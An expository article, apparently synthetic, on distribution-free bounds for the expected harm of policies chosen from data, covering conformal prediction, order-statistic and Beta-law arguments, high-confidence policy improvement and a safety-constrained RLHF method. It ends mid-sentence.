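# Distribution-free bounds on the expected harm of a learned policy

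## What it means to bound the harm of a policy chosen from data

A distribution-free bound on expected harm is a statistical upper limit on the average harm that a decision rule will do on new cases, when the rule was learned from data or picked from a set of candidates using data. The bound holds whatever process generates the cases, provided that the new ones come from the same source as the old. Statisticians obtain such bounds from cases held out of training. The methods apply to medical treatment rules, image classifiers and AI systems that act without a person checking each step.

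People who learn decision rules from data usually aim for a good average outcome, which can hide a lot of harm. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, give the example of an intervention that benefits 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. A decision-maker who maximises the average treats everybody, and so harms that 40%. They worry about rules used repeatedly and at scale, and they apply their method to an AI-powered intervention meant to weaken belief in conspiracy theories.

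### Policies, harm and expected harm

A policy is a rule that maps the known facts of a case to an action. In medicine, the facts might be a patient's age and test results, and the action is to treat or not to treat. A policy family is the set of policies a user chooses from. Often the policies in a family differ only in one setting, such as how confident a system must be before it acts.

Harm, written $H$, is a number from 0 to a known maximum $B$ that scores how bad the outcome of one case is. Many applications need only the values 0 and 1, but others need a finer scale. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier of MRI scans for which a missed stroke counts as 100 and the mildest mistake as 0.1. Setting the scale is a value judgement, and the statistical methods cannot detect a bad one.

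The expected harm of a fixed policy $\pi$ is its average harm over new cases from the same source:

$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[H(\pi)].$$

When harm is 0 or 1, expected harm is the probability that the next case ends in harm. A policy with an expected harm of 5% does harm in 500 of 10,000 cases, on average. That harm may fall unevenly across people. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, imagines a predictor with an overall error rate of 5% that errs for 10% of men and for no women, and remarks that both groups could object to the figure of 5%. A bound on expected harm has the same limitation, because it covers only the average over all cases, and a particular person or group may do much worse.

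The user sets a harm budget $\alpha$, the largest expected harm they will accept. A budget is easy to meet if the policy doesn't have to be useful. Jin and Egami point out that treating a randomly chosen share $\alpha$ of people stays within their budget, however bad the treatment. The user therefore has to search through candidate policies for a useful one whose expected harm stays within the budget.

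### Why the best-looking policy looks too safe

$R(\pi)$ is unknown, so we estimate it by the policy's average harm on a sample of cases, which we call the policy's score, $\hat R(\pi)$. If the user fixes the policy before looking at the sample, the score is an unbiased estimate of $R(\pi)$. But if the user picks a policy *because* its score is low, the score tends to underestimate the policy's expected harm. Each score is the true expected harm plus sampling error, so picking the lowest score favors policies whose harm the sample happened to understate.

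Suppose twenty policies each have an expected harm of exactly 10%, and all are scored on the same 100 cases. Assume for simplicity that they err independently of one another. Any one of them will do harm in about 10 of the 100 cases, give or take 3, and has only a 5.8% probability of doing harm in 5 or fewer. But the lowest of the twenty counts averages 4.8, and has a 69% probability of being 5 or fewer. So a user with a harm budget of 5% who picks the policy with the lowest count and trusts that count will conclude, about two times in three, that the policy is within budget, when its expected harm is twice the budget. On 100 fresh cases, the chosen policy would do harm in about 10.

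The general statement is short:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_j \hat R(\pi_j)\Big] \;\le\; \min_j R(\pi_j).$$

It holds because the lowest score is never above the score of any particular policy, including the truly best one. The gap tends to widen with more candidates and narrow with a larger sample. It also depends on how much the candidates' errors overlap. If twenty policies err on exactly the same cases, they are effectively one policy and there is no gap. Training is also a form of selection, on a far larger scale. A training algorithm searches an enormous set of possible rules for one that scores well on the training data, so a policy's score on that data deserves little trust.

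Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, describe the same trap in terms of tests. Suppose a safety test wrongly passes a bad policy with probability at most $\delta$. Run it on two policies with the same data, return whichever passes, and the chance of returning a bad policy can reach $2\delta$. They avoid this by splitting the data. One fifth goes into the search for a single candidate, and the remaining four fifths serve for one test of that candidate and nothing else. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns no policy. (It is also possible to test many candidates on the same data and correct for their number.)

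### Calibration cases and the meaning of "distribution-free"

The calibration sample consists of the $n$ held-out cases, which were not used to train the candidate policies. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) have a moderate number in mind, such as 500. Because the policies were not trained on these cases, the sample gives an unbiased estimate of the harm of any single policy. But users often choose a setting with the same sample, which reintroduces selection bias on a smaller scale, and a valid bound has to account for that.

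The calibration cases must also resemble the cases to come. The usual formal condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the cases, old and new together, does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. So are names drawn from a hat without replacement, although each draw affects the next. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives an example with two cases, each of which comes out 0 or 1. The outcomes (0,1) and (1,0) have probability 3/8 each, and (0,0) and (1,1) have probability 1/8 each. The cases are dependent, since a 1 in one makes a 1 in the other less likely, but swapping them leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Exchangeability fails when order carries information, for instance when the calibration cases date from January and the people applying in June have different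 problems.

A bound is distribution-free if it holds for any distribution of the data, provided the cases are exchangeable or independent. It doesn't assume that the data are normally distributed or that the trained model is accurate. Bates and colleagues note that the training data may even come from a different distribution, as long as the calibration cases and the new cases share one. Most of these bounds are also finite-sample, meaning they hold at every $n$. The bound still holds with a poor model, but the policy that satisfies it becomes useless, because the only way to keep harm low is to do almost nothing.

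### A running example

One example is a system that either acts on a case or hands it to a person. It gives each case a confidence score and acts when the score reaches a caution level $\lambda$. At higher levels the system acts on fewer cases, and at the highest level it hands over every case. Harm is 1 if the system acts and the action is harmful, and 0 otherwise. This definition counts handed-over cases as harmless, even though people make mistakes too, to keep the focus on the system.

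The user has $n = 500$ calibration cases and knows whether the system's action would do harm in each one. The harm budget is $\alpha = 5\%$. One of the guarantees below also uses a failure probability, $\delta = 5\%$. $R(\lambda)$ is the expected harm at level $\lambda$, and $\hat\lambda$ is the level the user picks with the calibration sample.

In the example, harm is monotone. Raising $\lambda$ can turn an action into a handover but never the reverse, so it never increases the harm on a given case. The highest level of $\lambda$ does no harm, so some level always meets the budget. The budget is a share of all cases, including those handed over. If the system acts on half of them, a budget of 5% allows one in ten of its actions to be harmful.

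An obvious rule is to choose the lowest level at which at most 25 of the 500 calibration cases, or 5%, come out harmful. This rule overshoots more often than not. At the level whose true expected harm is exactly 5%, the binomial distribution gives about a 55% chance that a sample of 500 contains 25 or fewer harmful cases, and whenever it does, the rule chooses that level or a less cautious one. The selection effect is much milder here than with the twenty policies, because neighbouring levels act on nearly the same cases. It is still large enough that 5% harm on the calibration sample is poor evidence that future harm will be at most 5%.

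### Two draws, three guarantees

The example has two sources of randomness. The first is the draw of the calibration sample, which determines the level the user picks and therefore the system's expected harm $R(\hat\lambda)$. The second is the draw of the next case, which determines whether that case ends in harm. The expected harm is random before the calibration sample is drawn, and a fixed but unknown number afterward.

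Suppose 1,000 offices install the same system. Each draws its own 500 calibration cases and uses them to set its own level, so each has its own long-run rate of harm. A guarantee can constrain these 1,000 rates in different ways.

The high-probability guarantee is

$$\mathbb{P}\big(R(\hat\lambda) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where the probability refers to the draw of the calibration sample, and the draw of the next case is already averaged inside $R$. In about 950 of the offices, or more, the rate of harm is at most 5%. The formula puts no limit on the rest, which had the bad luck of an unrepresentative sample.

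The average guarantee is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[H_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\big] \le \alpha,$$

where $H_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)$ is the harm on the next case and the expectation runs over both draws together. The mean rate across the offices is then at most 5%. Half of them could sit at 4% and half at 6%.

Under the asymptotic guarantee,

$$R(\hat\lambda_n) \le \alpha + \varepsilon_n, \qquad \varepsilon_n \to 0 \text{ in probability as } n \to \infty,$$

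with $\hat\lambda_n$ the level picked from $n$ cases. The overshoot $\varepsilon_n$ fades as the offices collect more cases, but the guarantee gives no figure for it at 500. In some methods the vanishing error sits in the failure probability instead. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "semi-safe" when it relies on a false but reasonable assumption, for example that an average of many outcomes follows a bell curve.

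At the same $\alpha$, the high-probability and average guarantees do not imply each other. The offices split between 4% and 6% satisfy the average guarantee, but half of them are over budget, so the high-probability guarantee fails. Conversely, if 950 offices do harm at a rate of 5% and the other 50 do harm in every case, the high-probability guarantee holds but the mean rate is 9.75%. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, derives the worst-case mean rate for prediction sets, $\alpha + \delta - \alpha\delta$, which also applies to any harm that is 0 or 1. Particular methods do better than this worst case.

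The assumptions differ as well. Vovk proves an average guarantee for exchangeable cases, and uses independent draws for the high-probability one.

### Where the methods come from

The oldest of these results comes from industrial quality control. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Wilks, Samuel Stanley* (2008), the Princeton statistician Samuel Wilks founded the theory of tolerance limits in 1941 to meet a need expressed by Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories, the originator of statistical quality control. Wilks showed that, for any continuous distribution, two suitably chosen order statistics (the values of a sample sorted by size) from a large enough sample enclose at least a stated fraction of the distribution with a stated probability. A manufacturer could therefore use the limits without assuming that output follows a bell curve. If a value outside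 the limits counts as harm, the result is a high-probability guarantee on how often harm occurs. Abraham Wald extended the theory to several variables in 1943, and John Tukey extended it to regions of any shape in 1947.

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, gives the average guarantee by a different method. It turns a model's single prediction into a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, averaged over samples and new cases. A 2002 version set aside a separate calibration sample, which reduced the computation enough to make the method practical for any model. In 2012, Vovk showed that this split procedure also carries a high-probability guarantee, at a somewhat worse error rate, and that this guarantee can be derived from the classical theory of tolerance regions. Bates and colleagues extended the high-probability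 guarantee from missed answers to any loss that shrinks as the prediction set grows, and conformal risk control later extended the average guarantee in a similar way.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from rewards, arrived at the question separately. Thomas and colleagues wanted to replace a working policy with a better one using only records of past behaviour. Because those records came from old policies, the researchers reweighted each outcome by how much more or less likely the new policy was to take the same actions. Their algorithm returns a policy whose performance falls below a baseline set by the user with probability at most $\delta$. It tends to need more data than ordinary reinforcement learning before it proposes any change. Jin and Egami use conformal methods to choose the policy. For each new person, they test the hypothesis that treatment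 would leave that person worse off, and they assign treatment only when the evidence against that hypothesis is strong enough.

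## The split-sample quantile bound

A hospital calibrates its treatment rule on one sample of patients. If that sample is unrepresentative, the hospital's later patients suffer, and better samples at other hospitals don't help them. Some people therefore want a high-probability guarantee.

A guarantee that holds only on average allows the error rate after some calibration draws to be far above the guaranteed level. Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, describe the extreme case, in which a method with an average error rate of 5% could be wrong on every new case after 5% of calibration draws and never wrong after the other 95%. One user in twenty would then have a policy that always fails, even though the average error rate would still be 5%.

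The simplest construction that rules this out has four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts and learn a policy on the first part.
2. Fix the policy.
3. Compute the harm $H_i$ that the policy does on each of the $n$ cases in the second part, which is the calibration sample.
4. Sort these harms and report the $k$-th smallest, $H_{(k)}$, as the bound $\hat q$.

The user sets the tail share $\gamma$ in advance, which determines which $k$ to use. The user then states that at most a share $\gamma$ of new cases will suffer harm above $\hat q$.

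Step 2 prevents selection bias. With the policy fixed, its harms on the calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable if the cases are exchangeable.

### The rank argument

Let $H_{n+1}$ be the harm on the next case, and suppose for now that no two harms are equal. Because the $n+1$ harms are exchangeable, the rank of $H_{n+1}$ among them, counted from the smallest, takes each value from 1 to $n+1$ with probability $1/(n+1)$.

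The next harm is below $H_{(k)}$ exactly when its rank is at most $k$. A rank of at most $k$ means that at most $k-1$ calibration harms lie below $H_{n+1}$, so the $k$-th smallest calibration harm must lie above it. Hence

$$\mathbb{P}\big(H_{n+1} \le H_{(k)}\big) = \frac{k}{n+1}.$$

The user wants this probability to be at least $1-\gamma$, and the smallest rank that achieves it is

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\gamma) \rceil,$$

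where the brackets mean rounding up. With $n = 500$ and $\gamma = 5\%$, $501 \times 0.95 = 475.95$, so the user reports the 476th smallest harm. It covers the next case with probability 476/501, or 95.01%.

Real harms are often tied because many cases do no harm at all. If we break ties at random, the rank of the next harm is still uniform, and whenever that rank is at most $k$, the next harm is at most $H_{(k)}$. The equality above becomes "at least", so the guarantee still holds. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, without ties, the coverage exceeds $1-\gamma$ by at most $1/(n+1)$, which is 0.2 percentage points at $n = 500$.

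The $n+1$ is there because the calibration harms cut the number line into $n+1$ gaps, and the next harm is equally likely to land in any of them. Using rank $\lceil n(1-\gamma) \rceil$ instead ignores the gap above the largest calibration harm. This mistake is small in large samples but serious in small ones. With $\gamma = 5\%$ and 500 cases, the uncorrected rank is 475, which covers the next case with probability 94.8%. With 20 cases, the uncorrected rank is 19, which covers the next case with probability 19/21, or 90.5%. The corrected rank is 20, the largest harm in the sample, and covers it with probability 95.2%.

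In very small samples the formula gives a rank larger than the sample size. With 18 cases and $\gamma = 5\%$, it gives $k = 19$. Even the largest of 18 harms covers the next one with probability only 18/19, or 94.7%, so no order statistic reaches 95% coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues set the quantile to infinity in this case. When harm has a known maximum $B$, the user can report $B$, which is a valid but uninformative bound. A usable bound needs $n \ge 1/\gamma - 1$, which is 19 cases for a tail share of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

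### A stricter rank for the sample actually drawn

The 95% in the rank argument averages over two draws, the calibration sample and the next case. The hospital has already drawn its sample. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that the harm on a new case is at most $x$. For a given sample, the share of new cases that the bound covers is $F(\hat q)$, which is called the realised coverage. A high-probability guarantee requires

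$$\mathbb{P}\big(F(H_{(k)}) \ge 1-\gamma\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

To find a rank that delivers this, let $q^*$ be the smallest value that covers a share $1-\gamma$ of new cases. The user doesn't know $q^*$, but it is a fixed number. The bound falls short only if $H_{(k)} < q^*$, and that happens only if at least $k$ of the $n$ calibration harms are below $q^*$. By the definition of $q^*$, each harm falls below it with probability at most $1-\gamma$. If the cases are independent, the number that do so follows a binomial distribution, so

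$$\mathbb{P}\big(F(H_{(k)}) < 1-\gamma\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{P}\big(\text{Binomial}(n,\,1-\gamma) \ge k\big).$$

The stricter rank is the smallest $k$ for which the right-hand side is at most $\delta$. With $n = 500$ and $\gamma = \delta = 5\%$, this rank is 484. The derivation also does not need to treat ties separately.

This bound needs a larger minimum sample. The highest bound the user can report is the largest harm in the sample, which falls below the true quantile with probability up to $(1-\gamma)^n$. Getting this probability below 5% takes 59 cases when $\gamma = 5\%$ and 299 when $\gamma = 1\%$.

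### The Beta distribution of realised coverage

Ranks 476 and 484 both come from one distribution. If harm has a continuous distribution, the values $F(H_1), \dots, F(H_n)$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, since each one is just the percentile at which a randomly drawn case falls. Realised coverage is therefore the $k$-th smallest of $n$ uniform numbers. For it to equal $u$, one of the numbers must be at $u$, $k-1$ below and $n-k$ above, which gives the density

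$$\frac{n!}{(k-1)!\,(n-k)!}\;u^{k-1}(1-u)^{n-k}.$$

This is the Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. It depends on neither the policy nor the distribution of harm, so a user can work out how much realised coverage will vary before collecting any cases.

The mean of this distribution is $k/(n+1)$, which matches the result of the rank argument. Choosing rank 476 puts the mean realised coverage just above 95%, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. Choosing rank 484 raises the mean to 96.6% and leaves no more than 5% of the distribution below 95%. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

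Hulsman proves that when harm has ties, realised coverage *stochastically dominates* the Beta distribution, meaning it is at least as likely as a Beta variable to exceed any given level. Ties can therefore make the bound more conservative than planned, but not less.

The exact binomial calculation is worth the extra work because a simpler bound can be too loose to use. Bian and Barber restate such a bound, due to Vovk, under which the error rate of the split method exceeds its nominal value by at most $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. At $n = 500$ and $\delta = 5\%$, this margin is 5.5 percentage points, so guaranteeing a tail share of at most 5% would require a negative nominal error rate, which is impossible. The binomial calculation gives the same guarantee by moving up eight ranks.

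The binomial count also requires independent cases, and it can fail when they are only exchangeable. As an artificial example, suppose a hat holds 501 names, each with a different harm, and the calibration sample is a random draw of 500 of them. The draws are exchangeable, but the next case must be the one name left, so once the sample is drawn, the bound is certain either to cover it or to miss it. At $\delta = 1\%$, the binomial calculation gives rank 487. The bound misses whenever the leftover name is among the 14 most harmful, which has probability 14/501, or 2.8%, nearly three times the 1% the user asked for.

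Cases held out for calibration cannot help to train the policy. Full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ avoid this loss. Full conformal prediction trains on all the data, retraining for every possible answer on the new case, and keeps the average guarantee. The jackknife+ retrains with each case left out in turn, and keeps a weaker average guarantee that allows up to twice the error rate. But Bian and Barber prove that neither method has a high-probability guarantee that holds for every learning algorithm. They construct an algorithm for which, in large samples, either method has a probability close to $\alpha$ of erring on nearly every new case.

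Nobody would use that algorithm in practice, and Angelopoulos and colleagues call a similar construction of their own highly degenerate. Full conformal prediction may well work properly with ordinary algorithms, but someone who must vouch for a policy without analysing how it was trained has good reason to hold out cases. Bian and Barber find one compromise, a version of cross-validation called CV+. With a few large folds, it has a high-probability guarantee at about twice the nominal error rate.

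### From a quantile to expected harm

So far the bound limits how many cases exceed $\hat q$, whereas the harm budget concerns the average. Suppose that at most a share $\gamma$ of cases suffers harm above some value $q$. The average is highest when every case at or below $q$ sits exactly at $q$, and every case above it reaches the maximum $B$. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}[H] \;\le\; (1-\gamma)\,q + \gamma B \;=\; q + \gamma(B - q).$$

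The inequality requires a known maximum harm. Without one, the share $\gamma$ of cases above $q$ could contain harms of any size, and a single catastrophe in a million cases could dominate the average without appearing in a sample of 500. Coppens and Patrinos (2023) also note in *Ordered Risk Minimization* that a confidence bound on a mean requires some assumption about the tail, and they assume a finite upper limit on the loss. The limit has to come from knowledge of the problem, such as how the harm scale was defined, and not from the largest harm in the sample.

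The inequality also requires its premise to be true of the $q$ that the user computed, and using rank 476 doesn't ensure that. The rank argument limits the chance that the next case exceeds $\hat q$, averaged over all the samples the user might have drawn. For any given sample, the share of cases above $\hat q$ is a fixed number, and it exceeds 5% in up to 47% of samples.

Suppose 6% of a policy's cases have a harm of 1 and the rest have a harm of 0, so the expected harm is 0.06. In about 15% of samples of 500, at most 24 cases are harmful. The 476th smallest harm is then 0, and the formula gives a "bound" of 0.05, which is below the expected harm.

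Rank 476 does support a claim about averages. Of the $n+1$ harms, at least $k$ are no larger than $H_{(k)}$ and the rest are no larger than $B$, and the next case is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$. The mean of $\hat q + \gamma(B-\hat q)$ over many calibration samples is therefore at least the expected harm, but the value from a single sample may be lower. With the stricter rank, the premise holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, and so does the bound on expected harm.

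As an example with graded harm, take $n = 500$, $\gamma = \delta = 5\%$ and $B = 1$, and suppose that the 484th smallest harm is 0.30. With 95% confidence, expected harm is at most

$$0.30 + 0.05 \times (1 - 0.30) = 0.335.$$

This bound is very loose. Expected harm equals 0.335 only if 95% of cases suffer harm of exactly 0.30 and the other 5% suffer the maximum of 1. If the lower 95% were spread evenly between 0 and 0.30, and the rest evenly between 0.30 and 1, expected harm would be 0.175. If the lower 95% suffered no harm and the rest suffered only slightly more than 0.30, it would be about 0.015. The bound is the same in all three situations, although expected harm varies by a factor of more than 20, because the formula uses a single order statistic and ignores the other 499 harms in the calibration sample, which could be used to distinguish them.

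### Using the whole distribution of harm

One more order statistic already helps a good deal. Suppose that the user splits the failure probability of 5% into two halves and applies the binomial calculation twice. At a failure probability of 2.5%, the 273rd smallest harm covers at least half of new cases, and the 485th covers at least 95%. If these harms are 0.05 and 0.31, then at least half of new cases have harm of at most 0.05, at least 95% have harm of at most 0.31, and the remainder have harm of at most 1. Expected harm is then at most

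$$0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.45 \times 0.31 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.2145,$$

compared with 0.335 before.

Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, carry this to its conclusion and use every order statistic at once. Their method finds numbers $b_1 \le \dots \le b_n$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $F(H_{(i)}) \ge b_i$ for all $i$ together. These numbers form a staircase that lies below the true distribution function $F$ everywhere. A distribution function that is lower everywhere puts more weight on large harms, so the mean computed from the staircase is an upper bound on expected harm:

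$$\mathbb{E}[H] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} (b_i - b_{i-1})\,H_{(i)} + (1-b_n)\,B, \qquad b_0 = 0.$$

The last term assigns the maximum harm to the share of cases that the sample cannot bound. The single-quantile formula is the special case in which the user knows only one step of the step function.

We still have to choose the $b_i$. The oldest method, based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, puts every step the same distance below the share observed in the sample. This makes the bound looser than necessary at the top of the distribution, where, by the Beta law, coverage varies much less than in the middle. Snell and colleagues get better results from the Berk–Jones statistic, which sets each $b_i$ at the same low percentile of the Beta distribution for its rank. The percentile is low enough for all $n$ statements to hold together with probability $1-\delta$.

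They tested the bounds on a system that labels objects in photographs, with a loss that combines missed labels and false ones. The average loss of the chosen predictor on test images was 0.048. Over 1,000 trials at $\delta = 5\%$, these were the average bounds:

| Method | Bound on average loss |
|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov band | 0.142 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus, a bound on the mean only | 0.097 |
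| Berk–Jones band | 0.088 |
| Waudby-Smith–Ramdas, a bound on the mean only | 0.055 |

So the Berk–Jones band does better than one of the bounds designed for the mean, and clearly worse than the other. Someone who knows in advance that they care only about expected harm is better served by a good bound on the mean. Snell and colleagues agree that methods focused on one target can be tighter. But the band bounds many quantities at once, including the mean, any single quantile, and the average harm among the worst-off 10% of cases. The guarantee still holds if a user decides which to report after seeing the data, or if an auditor asks for a different one later.

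Coppens and Patrinos approach the mean from a slightly different direction. They split the range of harm at the order statistics and let $W_i$ be the true share of cases between $H_{(i-1)}$ and $H_{(i)}$, with $B$ as the last value. Moving every case up to the top of its gap gives

$$\mathbb{E}[H] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} W_i\,H_{(i)}, \qquad H_{(n+1)} = B.$$

The user doesn't know the shares $W_i$ but knows their distribution across samples. For continuous harm, every combination of shares that sums to 1 is equally likely, which extends the Beta law to all the gaps at once. Coppens and Patrinos choose a set of weights large enough to bound the mean with probability at least $1-\delta$, and report the highest weighted average harm over that set. Because the set doesn't depend on the harms, it can be computed once for each sample size and kept in a table.

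*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, by Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), is a successor to the band method. It takes a fixed number $m$ of new cases and considers how many of their harms could fall into each of the $n+1$ gaps left by the $n$ calibration harms. Before anyone has seen the data, every possible set of counts is equally likely. With one calibration case and two new ones, for instance, zero, one or two of the new harms lie above the calibration harm, each with probability 1/3. For every set of counts, the method moves each new harm to the top of its gap and computes the resulting risk. The bound is the $1-\delta$ quantile of these risks. There are too many sets of counts to list, so in practice a computer draws them at random.

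Shi and colleagues used 200 calibration cases and 500 test cases, with a target risk of 0.4 and a failure probability of 10%. In the object-labelling task, they controlled the average of the loss quantiles between the 85th and 95th percentiles. The distance between the target and the risk on the test cases fell from 0.309 with a Berk–Jones band to 0.066 with the new method, a reduction of 78.64%. The system could also give shorter answers, with 3.1 labels per image instead of 5.1. The Berk–Jones band kept the risk below the target in all 1,000 repetitions, although 900 would have been enough, and the new method did so in 90.4% of them.

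None of the experiments measures the mean, so the 78.64% reduction is not evidence about expected harm. The main theorem also concerns the risk on a finite batch of $m$ new cases, not the expected harm over all future cases. An appendix treats the latter by letting $m$ grow without limit.

The proof also has a gap. It treats all sets of counts as equally likely given the observed calibration harms, but this is true only on average over calibration samples. If a sample is mild, more of the new cases will land in the top gaps. This does not affect the bound for a single quantile, because the sets of counts fall in the same order whatever the harms are. For a mean or a tail average, the order depends on the harms, so the proof needs a further step that Shi and colleagues do not supply. Coppens and Patrinos avoid the problem by fixing their set of weights before looking at the harms.

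### Critical caution levels in the running example

In the running example, harm is 0 or 1, so a quantile of harm gives little information. The user needs a caution level, which we can get from the ranks if we score each case by how much caution it takes to prevent harm.

Suppose the caution level moves in small steps. The critical caution level $c_i$ of a case is the lowest level at which the system does no harm on it. This is the bottom of the scale if the system's action would be harmless, and the first step above the system's confidence score if the action would be harmful. Because harm is monotone, the system does harm on the case at every level below $c_i$ and none from $c_i$ upward.

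The user sorts the 500 critical levels and sets $\hat\lambda = c_{(k)}$. The next case then ends in harm exactly when its critical level is above $c_{(k)}$. The rank argument and the binomial calculation both bound the probability of this event, with critical levels in place of harms. Expected harm at $\hat\lambda$ is the share of new cases with a critical level above it, so the tail share $\gamma$ serves as the harm budget $\alpha$, and the conversion from a quantile to a mean is exact.

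**Rank 476.** At $\hat\lambda = c_{(476)}$, 24 of the 500 calibration cases are still harmful, or fewer if some critical levels are tied. The next case ends in harm with probability at most 25/501, or 4.99%, which is within the budget of 5%. At rank 475, 25 harmful cases would remain and the limit would be 26/501, or 5.19%. The obvious rule from the previous section, which allowed 25 harmful cases in 500, was therefore too generous by exactly one case. Angelopoulos and colleagues express the same correction as a lower target for the calibration sample, $\alpha - (1-\alpha)/n$. Here that is 4.81%, or 24.05 cases, which again allows 24. (Conformal risk control gives this same level when harm is 0 or 1.)

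**Rank 484.** At $\hat\lambda = c_{(484)}$, 16 harmful cases remain. Expected harm exceeds 5% with probability at most

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\text{Binomial}(500,\,0.05) \le 16\big) = 3.43\%,$$

which is below $\delta = 5\%$. At rank 483, 17 harmful cases would remain, and the corresponding probability is 5.59%, which is too high. No rank gives exactly 5%, because the count of harmful cases moves in whole numbers.

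The calculation needs no penalty for searching through every caution level, because the policies are ordered so that more caution never adds harm. Each case therefore contributes a single number, and the search amounts to reading one value from a sorted list. Unrelated candidate policies have no such ordering, so choosing among them requires a correction for how many there are.

The high-probability guarantee makes the system hand over more cases. Sixteen cases in 500 is 3.2%, so the user leaves more than a third of the budget unused to guard against an unlucky sample. This unused share shrinks as the sample grows. With 5,000 calibration cases, the stricter rank leaves 224 harmful ones, or 4.5%, and the basic rank leaves 249.

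Critical levels can also handle graded harm if the user first picks a tolerable harm $q$. The critical level of a case is then the lowest level at which its harm is at most $q$, and the stricter rank limits the share of new cases with harm above $q$ to $\gamma$. Expected harm at the chosen level is at most $q + \gamma(B-q)$, so the user needs to choose $q$ and $\gamma$ to keep this bound within budget. With $B = 1$, a budget of 5% and $q = 0.02$, $\gamma$ can be at most about 3.06%. The user has to fix both numbers before looking at the calibration harms, since trying several pairs and keeping the most convenient one would reintroduce the selection problem.

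## Choosing among several candidate policies

Critical caution levels work for policies that differ in a single setting. But users often choose among candidates with no natural order, such as models from separate training runs or the same language model with different prompts. To keep the overall chance of releasing a bad policy below $\delta$, they can either test a single candidate or test several and make each test stricter.

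### One candidate, one test

High-confidence policy improvement, the method of Thomas and colleagues, uses one part of the data to search for a candidate policy and the rest for a single safety test. Because the user fixes the candidate before the test, the test can use the whole failure probability $\delta$, no matter how many policies the search covered.

In the running example, the user could use 100 of the 500 calibration cases for the search and test the selected policy on the other 400. The policy passes if at most 12 of those cases end in harm. A policy with an expected harm of exactly 5% would pass with probability 3.6%, and allowing a 13th harmful case would raise this to 6.1%. The selected policy may therefore do harm in at most 3.0% of the test cases, compared with 3.2% (16 of 500) for a user who had only one candidate.

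The search can use any method, because the guarantee comes from the test alone. But a poor search can waste the only test on a policy that fails, so Thomas and colleagues look for one that is likely to pass. For each policy in the search, their algorithm predicts the bound that the later test would compute from its larger sample. Among the policies predicted to pass, it picks the one with the best predicted performance. With little data, this search overfits and finds policies that seem certain to pass but then fail. To counter this, they consider only mixtures of a new policy with the existing one, and set the proportions by cross-validation.

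If the candidate fails, the user keeps a known policy. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) builds this fallback into the candidate itself. It lets the learned policy abstain on some cases, uses the baseline's action for those, and adopts the result only if a lower confidence bound shows an improvement over the baseline.

The guarantee limits how often the procedure releases a bad policy, but not the share of released policies that are bad. Suppose 1,000 teams run the procedure at $\delta = 5\%$. Of these, 900 have candidates just over budget, and 45 of those candidates pass by luck. The other 100 teams have good candidates, and 50 of those pass. The guarantee holds because only 45 of the 1,000 teams release a bad policy, but those 45 policies make up nearly half of the 95 released. A user who knows that most candidates are bad should choose a smaller $\delta$.

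Repeating the procedure also weakens the guarantee. Thomas and colleagues rerun it as new data arrive. Their paper originally gave $2\delta$ as the limit on the chance of accepting any bad policy over $k$ rounds, but Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to $\min\{1, k\delta\}$. Ten rounds at 5% could therefore carry a risk of up to 50%. *TAME* (2026) studies AI systems that improve themselves by editing their own prompts. It finds that when a policy has several objectives, losses can accumulate if each new version only has to pass a comparison with the previous one.

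*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) places the method in a wider framework. An algorithm is called Seldonian if the policy $\hat\pi$ it returns satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}\big(g(\hat\pi) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $g$ measures how far a policy exceeds a limit set by the user. Taking $g(\pi) = R(\pi) - \alpha$ gives the high-probability guarantee on expected harm. By convention, returning no solution counts as safe, which is reasonable only if the policy already in use is safe.

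*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) objects that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own solution but cannot regulate a policy that somebody else has trained. This is true of the algorithm as a whole, but its safety test alone works on any policy that someone finalized before seeing the test cases. If the policy fails, the test offers no way to repair it.

### A safety test for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply this design to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and training then pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted scores. Chittepu and colleagues use separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmfulness. From these they train a reward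 model and a cost model $C$, which gives a higher number to a more harmful answer. Their constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le \tau,$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the language model's answer, and $\tau$ is a threshold set by the user.

Training maximises reward while keeping a pessimistic estimate of the cost below $\tau$. The estimate is the average cost plus $K$ standard deviations, with

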